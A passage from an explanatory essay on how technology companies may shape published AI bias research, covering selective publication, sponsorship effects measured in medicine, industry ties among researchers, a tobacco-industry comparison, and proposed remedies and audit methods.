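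Two newer Californian laws protect some employees who speak out, but neither covers ordinary bias in an AI product. SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It covers reports of breaches of SB 53 itself and of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The other law stops employers from using non-disparagement terms to silence staff about unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment and discrimination. It would help a researcher who said her managers had discriminated against her, but not one who described how the company's software treated its customers.

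A whistleblower with a good legal claim may still lose their job. Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, two of the six researchers who made disclosures about Meta, did so anonymously while still working there. Meta dismissed DeFriez in January 2026 and Sevedge in May. Their lawyers allege retaliation, saying that each man was the only member of his team to lose his job at the time, and that Meta could identify them from published declarations, its records of who had opened which files, and hidden codes in documents. According to the lawyers, Meta told DeFriez that a reorganisation had eliminated his post. In July Grassley asked the company to answer the allegations by 5 August.

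## Does company control change what the published research says?

A company can influence published research in four ways. It can edit a paper, withhold it, or choose which outside researchers to fund, and researchers may avoid a subject because they expect trouble. There is direct evidence of editing, especially in Google's three papers, and former employees have described withheld studies. The influence of funding and avoidance is harder to document because the researchers involved may believe everything they publish.

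### How accurate papers can give a false picture

Suppose a company's researchers audit ten products and find a gap between groups in five of them. The company releases all five audits that found no gap, but only two of the five that found one. Outsiders would see a gap in two of seven audits and conclude that 29% of the products have a problem, when the true figure is 50%.

Every paper in this example is accurate. Peer reviewers could check all seven and find nothing wrong. More generally, if a share *s* of audits find a gap, and the company releases a share *p* of those and a share *q* of the others, readers see a gap in this share of the published papers:

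*sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

In the example, *s* is 0.5, *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 1. Running more audits would not help, because a hundred released at the same rates would still give 29%. Readers could calculate the true figure from the two release rates, but only the company knows them.

Something very similar happened with antidepressants. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 trials of these drugs from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files to medical journals. The table shows how unfavourable results became scarcer between the files and the journals.

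| | Trials | Negative or questionable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials in the group | 105 | 52 | 50% |
| Published | 77 | 25 | 32% |
| Published, and still presented as negative | 77 | 15 | 19% |
| The same, without a favourable slant in the abstract | 77 | 10 | 13% |

Non-publication accounts for the fall from 50% to 32%. The rest of the fall comes from how authors wrote up the published trials. In ten trials they left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one, and in five more they claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked. Changes to the text therefore distorted the record about as much as non-publication did.

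Drug companies may not have caused all of this, since authors and journals also tend to prefer positive results. Anybody can measure the loss in drug research because companies must register with the FDA any trial they intend to use to get a drug approved, but nobody keeps such a list of AI audits.

### What medicine has measured

The best evidence that company-sponsored studies report different results from other studies also comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

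Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often.

The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). Cochrane therefore attributes the difference to biases that the usual checks miss. Alternatively, companies may pay for trials of the products most likely to succeed, in which case some of the favourable results would be deserved.

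Cochrane rates the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The result on harms is the most relevant to AI bias, because an audit for racial bias is a study of harm. That result is also the weakest. It comes from only four papers, and its uncertainty range is 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies may have reported harms either more or less favourably than others. Medicine therefore offers limited guidance on bias audits.

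A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, is consistent with the main Cochrane result. Of 303 trials funded entirely by companies, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Both groups had some company funding, so the comparison can't show how fully independent trials would have turned out.

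There seems to be no published comparison of the results of company-funded and independent AI bias audits. Medical researchers can make such comparisons for drug trials and other treatment studies because most trial reports name their funders and many trials test similar treatments in similar ways. AI audits cover different products and groups and use different measures of error, and their authors often leave out who paid.

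### How common are company ties?

Studies of AI research have mostly counted ties between researchers and companies. In a survey of four universities, Abdalla and Abdalla found that companies had funded 58% of the AI ethics professors whose funding was known. When they also counted past jobs, internships and doctoral funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose history they could establish had a company tie. They could not classify another 16, who had published too little about their careers.

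In their tables, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on any aspect of AI and whose funding was known had received company money, which is again 58%. Companies therefore seem to have funded AI research at these universities in general, without singling out ethics researchers, although they could still have chosen the friendlier people within each group.

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, used software to search 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the papers whose authors all worked at universities mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Only three of all the papers searched had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The search counted a large grant and thanks to a friend at Google in the same way, so the 15% to 20% figure may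 overstate financial ties. The search also missed authors who had a company job and did not mention it.

Company authors have become more common since then, at least in research on language software. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28% of papers over the whole period had at least one company author, and more than a third did in 2024.

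Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for industry ties that readers could not see. They took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted funding, employment and joint papers with company staff if these fell within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

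About half of the papers (49%) had such a tie, but only 20% gave readers any sign of one. Among 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules seemed to cover. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whom the journals named.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about four in five of the papers had a company tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This figure depends on anonymous reviewers resembling the few who agreed to be named. The definition of a tie is also broad, so a scientist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the new paper is about Facebook. But public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

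The ties were also very unevenly distributed. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration, and nearly everyone with six or more papers in these journals had a tie. The study cannot show whether companies helped those researchers succeed or sought them out because they were already successful.

### Do companies study different subjects?

If companies steer research, their influence might show in the choice of subject. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, using papers from 2010 to 2022. They trained software to recognise research on the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, which they call responsible AI. They checked 500 of the software's decisions by hand and found that 92% were correct.

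Of 519 companies that held an AI patent and had published AI research, only 34.5% had published anything on responsible AI. Many of the others may sell products that raise few questions about responsible AI, so the trend at conferences is more informative. From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading AI conferences but stayed between 20% and 23% at three responsible-AI conferences, including FAccT.

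Ahmed and colleagues also compared 391 summaries of papers written only by company staff with 10,408 written only by academics. The company papers covered fewer themes and concentrated on bias, fairness in algorithms, software that can explain its decisions, and how people interact with AI. Academics wrote more about human rights, moral questions and the environment. So companies published on bias but tended to treat it as a technical problem that better software could solve. Either company control or the fact that companies hire engineers would produce this pattern.

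The same study also contains contrary evidence. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible-AI conferences had a company author, and Google, Microsoft and IBM published on the subject at rates similar to those of elite universities. Hagendorff and Meding likewise found that company papers used words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security" almost as often as academic papers did. But counting words can't show whether the authors criticised anything, and a paper on protecting a company's servers would also mention security.

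Company interest in bias may have faded since then. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It concluded that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias, while companies focused on testing models and making them follow human intentions.

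The word "only" is probably too strong. The researchers had an AI model put each paper into a single category, so a paper that tested a chatbot for racial bias could count as testing and not as bias. They also left out system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect bias work moving from papers to system cards. That move would still matter, because a bias test in a company's own product document does not go through outside peer review.

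In social media research, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found company ties more often than expected in papers on how people share misinformation, and less often in papers on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users, but it may also have arisen because scientists who already studied users were the ones who asked for company money.

### How influence can work without an order

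In October 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues described how companies can influence research without fraud, including by withholding internal studies and publishing selectively. They point to a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech was falling on every platform at the time, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed. They suspect that the company had tried other measures, but have no internal records to prove it.

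Researchers choose their methods before anyone writes a draft, and those choices can have the same effect as an edit. In a 2010 study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. In a later experiment on the 2020 US election, people who stopped using Facebook were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The probability of that result arising by chance was 1.5% before the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes at once and 7.6% afterwards, so they treated it as not significant, though it would have met the 2010 study's standard.

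This comparison is suggestive but not very strong. The correction is good practice, and the two papers appeared more than a decade apart. Outside academics also worked on the election study with Meta's researchers, although Meta had to approve its design. The comparison does show that a reasonable technical choice can remove a harm from a paper's conclusions.

A company can also influence published research without editing it, by funding researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeat. Manufacturers supported scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe, and those scientists became prominent partly because they had more money. An AI company could similarly fund people who look for bias in training data but not those who ask whether anyone should use the product at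 all.

The company has to do even less if researchers avoid sensitive topics on their own. After Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, a colleague asked what staff were now allowed to say. Cautious researchers could have responded by choosing safer topics, but nobody has measured how many did.

### Is this like tobacco?

Several critics compare technology companies with cigarette makers, Abdalla and Abdalla in the most detail. In 1954 American tobacco companies, facing evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to put people's health first. They also created a research council. By 1986 the council said it had spent over $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers.

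Most of that money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the funded science was sound, which made the council more useful to the companies as proof of good intentions.

Technology companies resemble the tobacco industry in several ways. They increased their spending on ethics when public opinion turned against them, and at Google, lawyers and public relations staff had a say in research. Dean defended Google by counting its papers on responsible AI, much as the tobacco council had counted its own papers.

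The comparison with tobacco is weakest on intent. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to hand over internal documents that showed what they knew and why they funded research. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have a similar plan, but argue that company money can distort research without one. Aitken and colleagues add that without proof of intent, or knowledge of what researchers would otherwise have done, it is very hard to tell corporate capture from useful collaboration. The documents that whistleblowers took from Meta are the closest equivalent to the tobacco documents so far, but they mainly concern children's safety.

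The products also differ. Cigarette makers could not remove the danger and still sell cigarettes, so honest research threatened their whole business. A company can often reduce bias in a face-analysis service and sell a better one, as Microsoft and IBM did after *Gender Shades*, so it has a reason to look for bias. The comparison fits better where the only remedy would cost the company much of its income. Simonite's sources described something like this at Google, saying that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising.

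Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose tobacco as a comparison partly because readers react badly to it. They found that, without the comparison, colleagues dismissed the idea that funding could influence them. The comparison may persuade readers, but disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google. The tobacco industry's history is more useful as a list of methods to look for.

### Remedies

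In their October 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose changes for journals, governments and funders. The table lists the main ones and a weakness of each.

| Proposal | What it would achieve | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register studies in advance | Outsiders could count studies that never appear | A company could look at its data first and register only promising studies |
| Enforce disclosure for authors, reviewers and editors | Readers would know who has ties | It does not show what a sponsor changed |
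| Give researchers a legal right to company data | Outsiders could study subjects a company avoids | The company still supplies the data |
| Make companies release internal research after a set time, or at least list their experiments | Withheld findings would come out | Companies might stop doing the research |
| Spend more public money on independent research | Academics would depend less on companies | Public budgets are far smaller |
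| Create an international panel like the one on climate change | Policymakers would get an independent summary | The panel would depend largely on what others publish |

Meta's research and development budget for 2024 was $43.8 billion, while US federal grants for research on misinformation totaled $267 million over four years. The two sums are not directly comparable because most of Meta's budget pays for building products, but even 1% of that budget would exceed the federal total.

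Listing experiments without their results looks like the best compromise for internal research. It would give outsiders the denominator missing from the worked example, and companies would have less reason to stop testing their products. None of the six proposals would reveal an edit such as Google's change from "concerns" to "considerations". Somebody independent would have to compare drafts to find such an edit.

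### The evidence that is missing

Companies have published findings that made their own systems look bad. Microsoft let Gebru present *Gender Shades*, and Twitter published its audits of photo cropping and its main feed. Strauss and colleagues mention Anthropic's research on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear, and its report that people had used its Claude model for recruitment fraud and malware. These cases show that companies don't suppress everything unfavourable, but a company could still release findings selectively, as the one in the worked example did while also publishing two unfavourable audits.

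The best evidence would be a complete log of company review. For each project, the log would need to contain:

- the date and subject of the proposal, including proposals that staff later dropped
- whether the draft reported a fault, and in whose product
- which departments read it and what changes they requested
- the text before and after review
- the decision, the delay and the reason given

Analysts could then compare papers that found a fault in the company's products with papers of similar quality that did not. Suppose a company reviewed 1,000 papers in a year and refused 20 of the 200 about bias (10%) and 40 of the other 800 (5%). If the true refusal rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. One large company's records for a single year could therefore be enough to detect a fairly modest difference.

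A difference between how a company treats bias papers and other papers would not prove unfair treatment, because the bias papers might be weaker or contain more legal errors. Outside experts could check this by grading the original drafts without knowing the company's decisions. An auditor bound to secrecy could run this check and publish only totals, which would protect trade secrets.

Public data might allow a rougher test. Google introduced its list of sensitive topics in June 2020, so a researcher could count Google's papers on listed and unlisted subjects before and after that date, and compare the change with that at other companies. A sharp fall only in papers on listed subjects would suggest that the rule discouraged or blocked research. But Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within nine months, and the field soon turned to large language models, so the cause of any fall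 would be hard to isolate.

Neither method would fully capture avoidance, because researchers abandon some ideas before proposing them. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had dropped a study of their employer's products and why. The answers would depend on memory and on who replied, but they could reveal studies that researchers were afraid to propose, which company records would not show.
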